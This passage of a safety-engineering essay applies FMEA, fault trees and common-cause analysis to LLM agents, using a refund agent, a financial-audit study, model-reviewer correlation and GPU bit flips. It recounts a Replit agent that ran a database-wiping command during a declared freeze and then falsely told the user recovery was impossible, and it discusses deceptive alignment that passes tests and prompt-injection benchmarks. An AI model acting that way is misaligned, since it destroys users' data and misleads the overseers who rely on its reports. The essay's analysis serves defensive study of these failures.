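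The list of failure modes depends on the architecture. MAST describes agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep their own private context. Repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations are all MAST modes, but they do not arise in that setting. Other modes appear that are not in MAST, such as a capability that goes undiscovered when agents assign work. The refund agent has only one model, so its designers could remove some entries from the middle row of the table, but they couldn't assume that the remaining entries were a complete list.

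### Failure modes from bug reports

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults into 34 types. The faults come from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 open-source projects. The largest group, with 72 faults, involves the software packages an agent needs to run, not its reasoning. For example, one agent framework would not install on Windows because it relied on a package that did not support Windows.

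Most of these faults are easy to notice. Of the 352 symptoms Shah and colleagues count, only 24 are anomalies in an agent's behaviour, such as repeating steps or departing from its role. Nearly all the others are crashes, rejected data, failed installations or other problems that a developer can see.

By contrast, experiments in *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, produced mostly silent semantic errors, and faulty runs often finished without any error signal. Both findings can be true, because developers file a report when something visibly breaks, while a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to report it. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners, who generally recognised the taxonomy from their own work. One objected that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong.

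An FMEA built only on bug reports would therefore have overly optimistic detection scores. The reports are more useful for filling in the causes column. Changes in external packages caused 26 of the 28 failed installations. The 24 behavioural anomalies, which are the hardest failures to detect, also seem to be the hardest to trace. Half came from how the system tracked its own state, and no other cause stood out as much.

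### Analysing the training process

Schmitt and colleagues' method, the ML FMEA, analyses the process that produces a model instead of listing everything the model might do wrong. It adapts the process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine each step of a production line. *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a public presentation by Torc, the self-driving truck company where Paul Schmitt works, divides model development into 11 steps. Developers define the problem and request data, then collect, combine, validate and prepare the data. They then train, tune and analyse the model, install it on the vehicle's computer, validate it again there, and study how it performs in use.

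For each step, the team writes down what the step is supposed to contribute, how that can fail, what could cause the failure and which established practice guards against it. Some of the examples from the presentation are:

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the data | corrupt records reach the training | an automatic check that every record has the expected structure |
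| Train the model | the model fits its training examples too closely | repeated training and testing on different parts of the data |
| Install the model | the vehicle's computer has too little memory or processing power | an automatic check of the model's needs before release |
| Install the model | poor monitoring hides a decline in performance | a log of predictions, with alerts at set thresholds |

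Schmitt's team filled in a template with all the failure modes and causes they could think of, and released it openly. It is a practical answer to the open-ended list, since an engineer can check every cause in it. The severity column is less convincing because nobody can predict which wrong output a batch of corrupt records will lead to, and so how much harm it will do on the road. The method also rests on the assumption that a good process yields a good model. The FAA objected to the draft aviation standard on the grounds that someone still has to measure the finished model, and the same objection applies here.

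A shop that rents its language model can carry out only a few of the 11 steps itself, such as defining the problem, validating the installed model and monitoring it in use. But the shop also has a small process of its own, in which staff write the agent's instructions, replace policy documents and switch to new model versions. A process FMEA of those tasks would have a good chance of catching the old policy document, because the method is designed to find failures such as "the new document is added but the old one stays".

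### Five rows for the refund agent

The table below shows an ordinary FMEA of the refund agent, with invented scores. A detection score of 10 means nothing would reveal the failure before it did harm. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN).

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | fetches the old policy | refund outside the shop's rules | 5 | 4 | 8 | 160 |
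| Staff approval | employee approves a large refund without reading it | large wrong payment | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Order tool | returns another customer's order | wrong refund, and private data disclosed | 7 | 2 | 9 | 126 |
| Model | promises the money two days too early | mild annoyance | 2 | 7 | 9 | 126 |
| Payment tool | pays, but its confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again | second payment, unless the approval check finds the first | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |

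This calculation gives the same urgency to disclosing a customer's private data and to promising a refund for Tuesday that arrives on Thursday, though most shop owners would consider the disclosure more urgent.

Hospitals also use the RPN, and its defects are well known there. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren et al., 2026), a study of proton therapy for cancer, discusses several. One is that the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying it by the other scores has no clear meaning. Another is that ties between RPNs are common, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products.

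The RPN also magnifies small differences of opinion. If another team scored the old policy one point lower in each column, its RPN would be 4 × 3 × 7 = 84, and the row would drop from first place to fourth. Scores one point higher in each column would give 6 × 5 × 9 = 270. Two sensible people could easily differ by one point, especially when scoring a language model with no service history.

Emert and colleagues still used RPNs, but to make comparisons. They had experts score 44 failure modes in a treatment process, first without any checks on the individual patient's plan and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files lowered the total risk score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and an independent calculation of the dose by 8.5%. They warn that these figures are not estimates of clinical risk. But a comparison is easier to defend than a single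 RPN, because a group that scores too harshly will probably do so in both cases. The shop could score its agent with and without the approval check in the same way.

The car industry gave up the RPN in 2019, when its American and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. Teams still give three scores, but instead of multiplying them, they look up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. A high priority means the team must either improve the design or its controls, or write down why the existing controls are enough.

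In the handbook's table, the other customer's order is medium and the early promise is low, which separates the two rows that shared an RPN of 126. The old policy and the unread approval are also medium, and the lost confirmation is also low. This ranking is better, but it still depends on an occurrence score, which may stop being valid as soon as the supplier replaces the model.

### A failure mode that passes its tests

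*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts FMEA to advanced AI and includes deceptive alignment as a failure mode in its example. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training and testing, but pursues some other goal when it expects to get away with it. This is very different from a component fault such as a broken resistor, and filling in its row of the FMEA table shows where the method starts to fail.

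Severity is the easiest column to fill in, and it depends more on the agent's tools than on the model. A deceptive model in the refund agent could pay out many refunds below the €200 limit. The same model with access to a company's servers could do far more damage. Occurrence is harder to score because there is no record of past failures, so an optimist might write 1 and a pessimist 8.

The detection column normally records how likely the tests and checks are to reveal a failure, but here the failure consists in passing the tests. Adding more tests of the same kind would not lower the score. With severity and detection both at 10, the RPN ranges from 100 to 800 depending on who scores occurrence, and this range only reflects the disagreement people had before they started the analysis.

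Deceptive alignment also doesn't fit well in the failure mode column, because it is closer to a dormant fault. It would lead to ordinary failure modes, such as an improper refund or a misleading log entry, which a careful FMEA already lists whatever their cause. But those failure modes are usually scored as if they were accidents. A deceptive model could make several parts of the system fail at once and time the failures for when the checks were weakest. FMEA does not represent this because it considers failures one row at a time.

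The row still has some practical use because it directs attention to safeguards that work even if the model is dishonest, such as the refund agent's approval check. Touzet and colleagues similarly want firm guarantees against the most severe risks, like those in other safety-critical industries, as well as probability estimates. They admit that current models cannot provide such guarantees, because the models' inner workings come from training and are not designed piece by piece.

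### Sorting the alarms of an audit agent

Engineers usually carry out an FMEA during design. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used part of the method later, to sort the alarms that monitoring software raised about an agent. The agent, an early version of a system for financial audits, compared invoices, orders, delivery notes and bank statements to find bills that a company owed but had not recorded properly.

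The researchers generated ten documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of the manufacturers, they ran the agent twice, once on clean documents and once on a copy with a single deliberate error, such as a wrong total, a mismatched quantity or dates in an impossible order. The errors ranged from obvious to barely visible. The other 20 manufacturers had only a clean run, for a total of 220 runs.

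The monitoring software assigned each finding one of four severity classes adapted from an American military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. People would investigate findings in the top two classes, and software would track the rest. The 220 runs produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,210 were marginal and 243 were critical, so people would have had to investigate about 2.3% of them.

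That reduction is less impressive than it seems, because 220 of the 243 critical findings were false alarms from a single monitor that went off once in every run. It was triggered because the agent processed only 10 of 20 expected documents, but the other ten were hidden files that a Mac had created and the simulator had counted by mistake. Boston and colleagues report this error and note that without it only 23 findings would need a person's attention, an even larger reduction.

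The sorting also involved very little judgement. In the results, a finding's class depended only on which monitor had raised it, not on the likelihood or extent of the failure. The list for reviewers was therefore short largely because of the sorting rule, and its length doesn't show that the 10,210 findings on the other list were unimportant.

The marginal findings may have been important. Nearly all of them, 10,057, came from a monitor that checked whether the data the agent extracted appeared in the documents. These all occurred because the agent treated every document as an invoice, even bank statements and delivery notes. This defect helped cause the agent to miss every error in the experiment. The study defines a failure that "misses significant findings" as critical, yet the system classified this one as marginal, 46 times per run, and left it for software to track. Boston and colleagues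 do list it among the defects to repair first, but they knew about it in advance, and a reviewer who saw only the critical findings would not have known.

Boston and colleagues had expected the monitors to behave differently on documents with deliberate errors, but the clean and faulty runs were indistinguishable. The agent treated every document as an invoice, and the component that was supposed to compare documents never received any, so it reported "pass" every time. The agent's output was the same whether a total was right or wrong.

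The masking was complete because both defects affected every run in the same way. Boston and colleagues expect a defect that appears only in some cases, such as those with long documents, to hide errors in those cases and leave errors in other cases visible. They tested one system with two known defects on synthetic data, and no outside group has yet repeated the work on a different agent. Four of the five authors also work for Reins AI, an agent reliability company that has an interest in the paper's advice to start monitoring early. The failure to tell clean runs from faulty ones is easier to trust than the workload figures because it contradicted the team's prediction.

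It matters for FMEA because of the detection score. An analyst working from the audit agent's design would have seen a component that compares documents and given a mismatched quantity a detection score of 2. The correct score was 10, because the component ran without reporting an error but had nothing to compare. Thinking about mismatched quantities would not have revealed this.

Alarms can mislead in the same way. The monitor for extracted data went off in every run that contained an error, but it also went off in every clean run, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. A detection score needs the alarm rate for both kinds of run. Evaluators can measure both rates by injecting the same error into some runs, leaving it out of others, and checking whether any monitor responds differently.

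In the refund agent, the lost confirmation has the lowest RPN of the five rows, at 36, because the approval check should stop the second payment. Suppose that after a software update the check receives an empty payment history. It still runs, finds no earlier refund and approves the second payment. The detection score rises from 2 to 10, which raises the RPN from 36 to 180, the highest in the table.

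## A fault tree for an agent that deleted a production database

In the refund agent, an empty payment history does harm only if the payment tool also loses a confirmation. A fault tree can show this combination with an AND gate. An accident in July 2025 suits a fault tree because most of the safeguards against it failed and one held.

### The accident

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses. That July, he was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. Instructions in a file called replit.md required the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the German technology news site heise. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed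 to change nothing.

The agent queried the app's database, which appeared to be empty, and then ran `npm run db:push` without asking. Developers usually give that name to a script that changes a database's structure to match the program's code, which can mean removing tables. The command wiped the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

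The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because rollback did not cover databases and every version was gone. Both statements were false. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report by The Register reprinted by the AI Incident Database, includes Lemkin's 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Neon, the database company behind the feature, had also described how the feature restored code and data together.

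The accounts differ on some details. SaaStr connects Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, whereas The Register connects them to another episode, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Fortune (2025) describes the deleted database as a live company database, while heise reports that the data were real but the app was a demo. It is also unclear why the agent ran the command. Its explanation was that it had "panicked", but a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it may not match what caused the command.

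NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem. The company began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also improved the rollback system and announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without letting the agent make any. Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation, which should help the agent answer questions about recovery correctly. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

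### Building the tree

The top event is the permanent loss of production data. Four things must all happen to cause it, and two of them can happen in more than one way:

- The agent issues a destructive command.
- The agent has credentials, such as a password or key, that reach the production database.
- No effective approval check stops the command, because either there is no check or the check lets the command through.
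- No usable backup exists, because nobody made one, or it will not restore, or nobody tries to restore it in time.

An AND gate joins the four events, and OR gates join the alternatives within the last two. With two ways for approval to fail and three for the backup, the tree has 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 minimal cut sets. Each has four members, so in theory no combination of three or fewer failures can permanently destroy the data.

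| Event | Did it happen in July 2025? |
|---|---|
| Destructive command | Yes, the agent ran it during the freeze |
| Credentials that reach production | Yes, preview, testing and production shared one database |
| No effective approval check | Yes, the permission rule was only text for the agent to read |
| No usable backup | No, the rollback worked |

The table does not list the permission rule as an approval check because such a check must be able to stop a command, and neither replit.md nor the freeze could. Both were instructions to the model, so they belong in the first branch, where they may have made a destructive command less likely. Counting them as two more safeguards would multiply the result by two more small probabilities, even though both relied on the same model following its instructions.

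The backup branch was also closer to failing than the table suggests. The backup existed, but the agent had told Lemkin that it didn't, and SaaStr wrote that this nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent for long enough, the backup might have expired unused. One agent could therefore cause both the deletion and the failure to restore, which the tree shows as separate events.

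### The arithmetic

Suppose that, in a given working session, the agent issues a destructive command with probability 0.001, its credentials reach production with probability 0.2, no effective check stops the command with probability 0.05, and no usable backup exists with probability 0.02. All four numbers are invented. If the events are independent, then

P(permanent loss) = 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0000002

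The probability of a loss is 2 in 10 million per session. At that rate, a company that runs ten sessions a day would average one loss about every 1,400 years. A service that runs a million sessions a week would see about ten losses a year among its customers.

One way to compare the safeguards is to suppose that each fails completely while the others stay as they are:

| Event that becomes certain | Chance of permanent loss per session | Increase |
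|---|---|---|
| Credentials reach production | 1 in 1 million | 5 times |
| No effective approval check | 4 in 1 million | 20 times |
| No usable backup | 10 in 1 million | 50 times |

By this measure the backup matters most, and it saved the data in July 2025. Because of the shared database and the lack of an enforced check, two of the four probabilities were 1, so the chance of permanent loss was 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000 per session. Once the agent had run the command, the chance was 0.02 and depended only on the backup.

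The ranking changes when the goal is to decide what to improve. Halving any of the four probabilities halves the result, so the best one to work on is the one engineers can reduce by the largest factor, which is the credentials probability. If separate databases cut it from 0.2 to 0.001, the chance of loss falls by a factor of 200, to 1 in a billion. To get the same result from the backup, the company would have to show that restores fail only once in 10,000 attempts, which would take a great many trials. Replit's decision to separate the databases first was therefore sensible. Separation also prevents temporary losses, which a backup cannot do.

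This tree leaves out temporary losses. According to heise, Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work to the deletion even though the data came back. If the top event were any deletion of production data, the backup branch would drop out and the result would be 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. For an app set up like Lemkin's, it would be 1 in 1,000. An analyst who chose only permanent loss as the top event could report a low probability and miss the risk of this kind of disruption.

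### Where the model's probability could come from

The 0.001 for a destructive command is the hardest of the four numbers to defend because there is no handbook of failure rates for language models. The company can estimate other numbers by counting the agents that hold production credentials and by practising restoring backups.

Testing can put an upper limit on the rate of destructive commands if the rate isn't too low. If the true rate were 0.001 per session, the chance of seeing no destructive command in n sessions would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 sessions. So 3,000 clean sessions would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001. Running 3,000 sessions is feasible, but testing the top event directly would take about 15 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical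 testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Multiplying several larger probabilities would avoid this problem only if the failures were independent, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates either.

A test of 3,000 sessions would also have to resemble real use. Agents vary more between runs than their average scores suggest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it.

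For each task, the researchers took the share of successful runs, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. It was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but to take them in a different order. The order could matter a lot with a database, because an agent can't copy a table it has already deleted.

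A fault tree would show the same failure probability, 0.2, for an agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks and for one that fails any task one time in five. Engineers could find the tasks that the first agent fails and keep it away from them. With the second agent, they could learn little about the next run from a successful rehearsal.

Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, for example through timeouts. But some models did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. So a rate that engineers measure with one carefully written set of instructions may not hold for users who phrase their requests differently.

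In the study, the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. But each model had only 130 baseline runs on those tasks (26 tasks, five runs each). A model that issues a destructive command once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 12% chance of doing so at least once in 130. The study was designed to compare agents, and its results cannot supply a probability for the first branch of the tree.

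Splitting the branch might help. In Lemkin's case the agent acted after the database appeared to be empty. Suppose the database appears empty in one session in 200, and the agent responds with a destructive command one time in five. The product is again 0.001. Engineers could estimate the one-in-five rate from a few hundred tests, because they can inject an empty query result into every test. They would still need data from real use to estimate how often queries come back empty. A software bug that made every query come back empty would raise the overall rate from 0.001 to 0.2 without any change in the model.

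Changing the model would also make the rate outdated. According to heise, Lemkin had apparently switched from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4, partly because of cost.

### Two reviewers

One way to strengthen the approval branch is to have a second model also review each command. If each reviewer misses 1% of bad commands and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of bad commands.

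Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. When that cause is present, both components fail. With a failure probability p for each, the chance that both fail is roughly

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 0.3, this gives 0.003 + 0.000049, or about 0.3%. The pair misses about 30 times as many bad commands as it would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these misses come from the shared cause, so adding more reviewers with the same weakness would hardly reduce them.

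In the tree, the probability of having no effective check was 0.05. A second check of the same quality would lower it to 0.0025 if the two checks failed independently, making permanent loss 20 times less likely. With a β of 0.3, the second check would lower the probability only to about 0.016, making permanent loss about three times less likely, which may still justify adding it.

The two reviewers also have to catch the dangerous commands that a capable agent actually issues. A missed share of 1% might come from a test full of obviously dangerous commands, such as one that deletes every file. A capable agent presumably issues a dangerous command because it looks reasonable given what the agent has read. The name "db:push", for example, doesn't mention deletion. A reviewer that reads the same material is likely to find the command reasonable too.

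### Programs that fail together

The classic test of independence is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment on whether separately written programs fail separately. This mattered for N-version programming, in which several programs do the same job and the system takes the majority answer. In the experiment, reported in a conference paper in 1985 and a journal article in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. It had to pass tests on 200 typical inputs before running on a million more.

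*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) found that the programs were individually very reliable but failed together far more often than independence would allow. Six programs never failed. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson) reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that voted. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer. But if three programs with an average failure rate of 0.0007 failed independently, two or more would fail together only about 1.5 times in a million, rather than the 40 in a million observed.

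Some programs had faults in quite different parts of the code but failed on the same input, because that input was hard to handle.

The critics included Algirdas Avižienis, a founder of N-version programming who later co-wrote the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. They argued that the students had followed a casual process and that a stricter one would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had reached the same conclusion with a method close to the critics' own. Their reply is convincing on the narrow question, because they had claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs, and nobody had shown that a stricter process would restore it.

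Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

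Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Programs written in different languages by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

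Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but it is weaker than it looks because 27 of the 48 programs were flawless on these inputs. A group with at least two flawless members always has a correct majority, and 10,296 of the groups meet that condition. A single very bad program also accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily removes such an outlier. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

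*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of more ordinary programming problems. It tested 12 models on 224 problems from programming contests. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. That percentage fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the programming language or prompt style made much less difference than changing the model.

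### Models that make the same mistakes

A reviewer judges a command rather than writing a program, so studies of models that answer questions are a closer comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one collection, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

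The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor, which concerns how often both are wrong. A reviewer that can only approve or reject a bad command has one possible wrong answer, which is to approve it, so two mistaken reviewers always agree. The study's result about accuracy is more worrying for a system with two reviewers, because a company would naturally choose the two best models it could get.

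Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured how often models are wrong together. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected for the vote if errors were independent.

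Kohli also expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped, even with access to the correct answers.

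The same correlation gives a rough check on the invented beta factor. If two reviewers each miss a share p of bad commands, the chance that both miss a given one is p² + φp(1 − p). With p at 0.01 and φ at 0.391, this is about 0.4%, close to the 0.3% from the beta factor. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, and people also disagreed about many of those. The correlation might be quite different for rare mistakes on clear-cut commands. Still, a beta factor of 0.3 no longer looks especially pessimistic.

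### Making the safeguards less alike

Engineers can reduce dependence, most easily by using different models. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, this raised the benefit of voting from less than 30% to a little over 40% of the ideal for independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes part of the remaining dependence among model judges to shared training data and similar post-training, neither of which a customer can change.

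Giving the reviewers separate information addresses a different cause. If two models both read the agent's false summary that the database is empty, they may both approve the command to delete it. A reviewer that counts the rows and looks up whether the database is the production copy doesn't depend on the summary. Separate information also helps reveal a shared mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error common to all judges from their scores alone. Someone has to compare the scores with something outside the panel, such as a sample of commands whose effects are already known.

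People also need a source of information other than the agent. Lemkin first learned about the rollback from the agent that had deleted the data, and later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge its claims. A company could print the recovery procedure in a manual and have staff practise it every few months, so that nobody has to ask the agent during an emergency whether a backup exists.

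The strongest step is a deterministic check, which follows fixed rules, and it works better in the database itself than as a filter on command text. A filter that searches for words such as "delete" would have passed npm run db:push, as a model reviewer might have. A database permission applies to what the command tries to do, whatever its name, and no argument the agent makes can change it. Someone can still set the permission up wrongly, but engineers can test it by attempting a forbidden change and seeing whether the database refuses.

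Replit now has a restriction of this kind. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a separate copy of it. Users can also restore production data to an earlier moment, up to 7 days back on one plan and 28 days on others, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. A user who wrongly believes that recovery is impossible could miss this window.

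The agent can also still affect production through publishing. If it removes a column or table from the development database, Replit applies that change to production when the user publishes the app. The publishing screen marks changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and requires approval. For this route, the approval branch of the tree depends on whether the user reads the warning before clicking.

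## Bit flips in the memory that holds a model

Language models run on physical chips, and engineers have measured for decades how often chips fail, although no handbook gives failure rates for the models themselves. A model's weights are usually stored as bits in the memory of a graphics processor, or GPU. If a single bit changes, the model keeps running, but with one weight slightly or wildly different. A bit flip is a random hardware fault, the kind for which ISO 26262 sets numerical targets, so the older methods ought to fit it better than any other model failure.

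A particle from cosmic radiation can flip a bit without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a soft error. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) also lists shrinking transistors and low operating voltages as causes. Errors from worn or defective circuits, by contrast, recur. When either kind of error produces a wrong result without triggering an alarm, the outcome is called silent data corruption.

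### What error-correcting memory repairs

Most GPUs in data centres protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC). It usually stores a few check bits with each word of data, so any two valid words differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored word is still closest to the original, and the hardware restores it. After two flips, the word may be equally close to the original and another valid word, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. After three, it may be one flip away from a different valid word, and the hardware then changes it to that wrong word without raising an alarm.

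ECC therefore cannot correct two flipped bits, but it normally detects them. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, the affected application is shut down after such an error. The refund agent's model would crash in the middle of a conversation, but it would not keep handling refunds with a damaged weight.

A damaged weight stays in use only if ECC is missing, switched off or defective, or if more than two bits in a word flip. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* makes the last case plausible, because it describes neutron-beam tests in which multi-bit errors clustered. It proposes codes that would cut the risk of silent corruption by a factor of up to 100,000 compared with the usual codes.

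### One weight, two flips

The damage depends mostly on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit turns 0.5 into about 0.504. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Sun and colleagues use this example to explain why models with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits were much less affected. The compressed formats cannot represent a value that large.

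*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested one and two random bit flips in a 16-bit weight on Phi, a small Microsoft model. Phi's average accuracy over 13 tasks was about 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two. The paper calls the second drop slight, but the total loss more than doubled. This roughly matches the odds of hitting the top exponent bit, which are one in sixteen for a single flip and one in eight for two.

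Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults into models that answered questions, translated, summarised and solved mathematics problems. Performance fell by 2.28% on average. The largest drop was 13.09%, when Qwen2.5-7B solved school mathematics problems with two flipped bits in a weight. Faults in weights did more harm than faults in calculations because the model reuses a damaged weight for every piece of text it writes. Some of the resulting answers were gibberish, and others were fluent but wrong.

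Both studies ended their analysis at the model's answer. An agent's answer may be a tool call, and after receiving the tool's reply, the model may detect its mistake or compound it.

### Agents with a damaged model

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, traced the effects of bit flips through whole agent runs. For each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped until the run ended. The tools and all other software worked normally. They tested three open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, on 218 tasks. More than 4,300 of the 6,814 runs had a fault.

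The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench asks for commands to smart-home devices. AgentDojo gives an agent tools and a task, but hides an attacker's instructions in the material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in situations where it could take a harmful action on its own initiative. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B:

| Benchmark | Measure | No fault | Two flipped bits |
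|---|---|---|---|
| HomeBench | exactly correct answers | 75.6% | 71.4% |
| HomeBench | average output, in tokens (pieces of text) | 1,656 | 2,505 |
| AgentDojo | tasks completed | 56.0% | 52.3% |
| AgentDojo | successful prompt injections | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Agentic Misalignment | harmful actions | 33.3% | 42.2% |

The most striking change is the 51.3% increase in HomeBench output. Rubey and colleagues' breakdown shows that, across all three benchmarks, 96% of the additional tokens came from runs with a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from a token storm on AgentDojo, the only benchmark that allowed a second attempt. Most of the extra text therefore came from agents failing, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to agents recovering from errors. A lower output limit would remove much of it.

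The test design also partly explains why the agent never recovered. AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action, so the agent never got another try. A real pipeline could clear a soft error by loading a fresh copy of the model, then repeat the step.

Qwen3.6-27B did better with malformed tool calls, which don't have the form the tool requires. It still completed the task in 24.4% of the runs that contained one, compared with only 3.3% for Granite4.1-30B. Sometimes the Qwen agent detected that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. In other cases it found the mismatch by comparing its call with the tool's description.

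It is much less clear how many malformed calls the faults caused. The figure for the third model, Qwen3.8-27B, is 61.4%, which the table gives as a share of faulted runs and the text as a share of all tool calls. The table's version conflicts with the reported overall success rate of 57.0%. If 61.4% of runs contained a malformed call and 25.9% of those succeeded, the overall rate could be at most 54.5%, even if all the other runs succeeded. Unless the figures come from different sets of runs, the text is probably right.

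Under either definition, the comparison lacks a rate for runs without a fault. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.0% of its AgentDojo tasks without flipped bits and a higher share with them. That improvement would be unlikely if the fault had ruined most of its tool calls, so the model may well write many malformed calls even without a fault.

Some faults produced actions that were fluent and valid but wrong, including a misread number and an unjustified change to a transaction. These errors worry a safety engineer more than token storms, which any length limit will expose. Rubey and colleagues give examples of such errors but don't report how many occurred. The refund agent's approval check would catch a misread price but not a misread delivery date.

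### One fault that helped attackers

On average, the flipped bits barely affected security. The success rate of prompt injections changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in each of the three models, and fell in two. These figures cover only pairs of runs in which the agent completed its task both with and without the fault.

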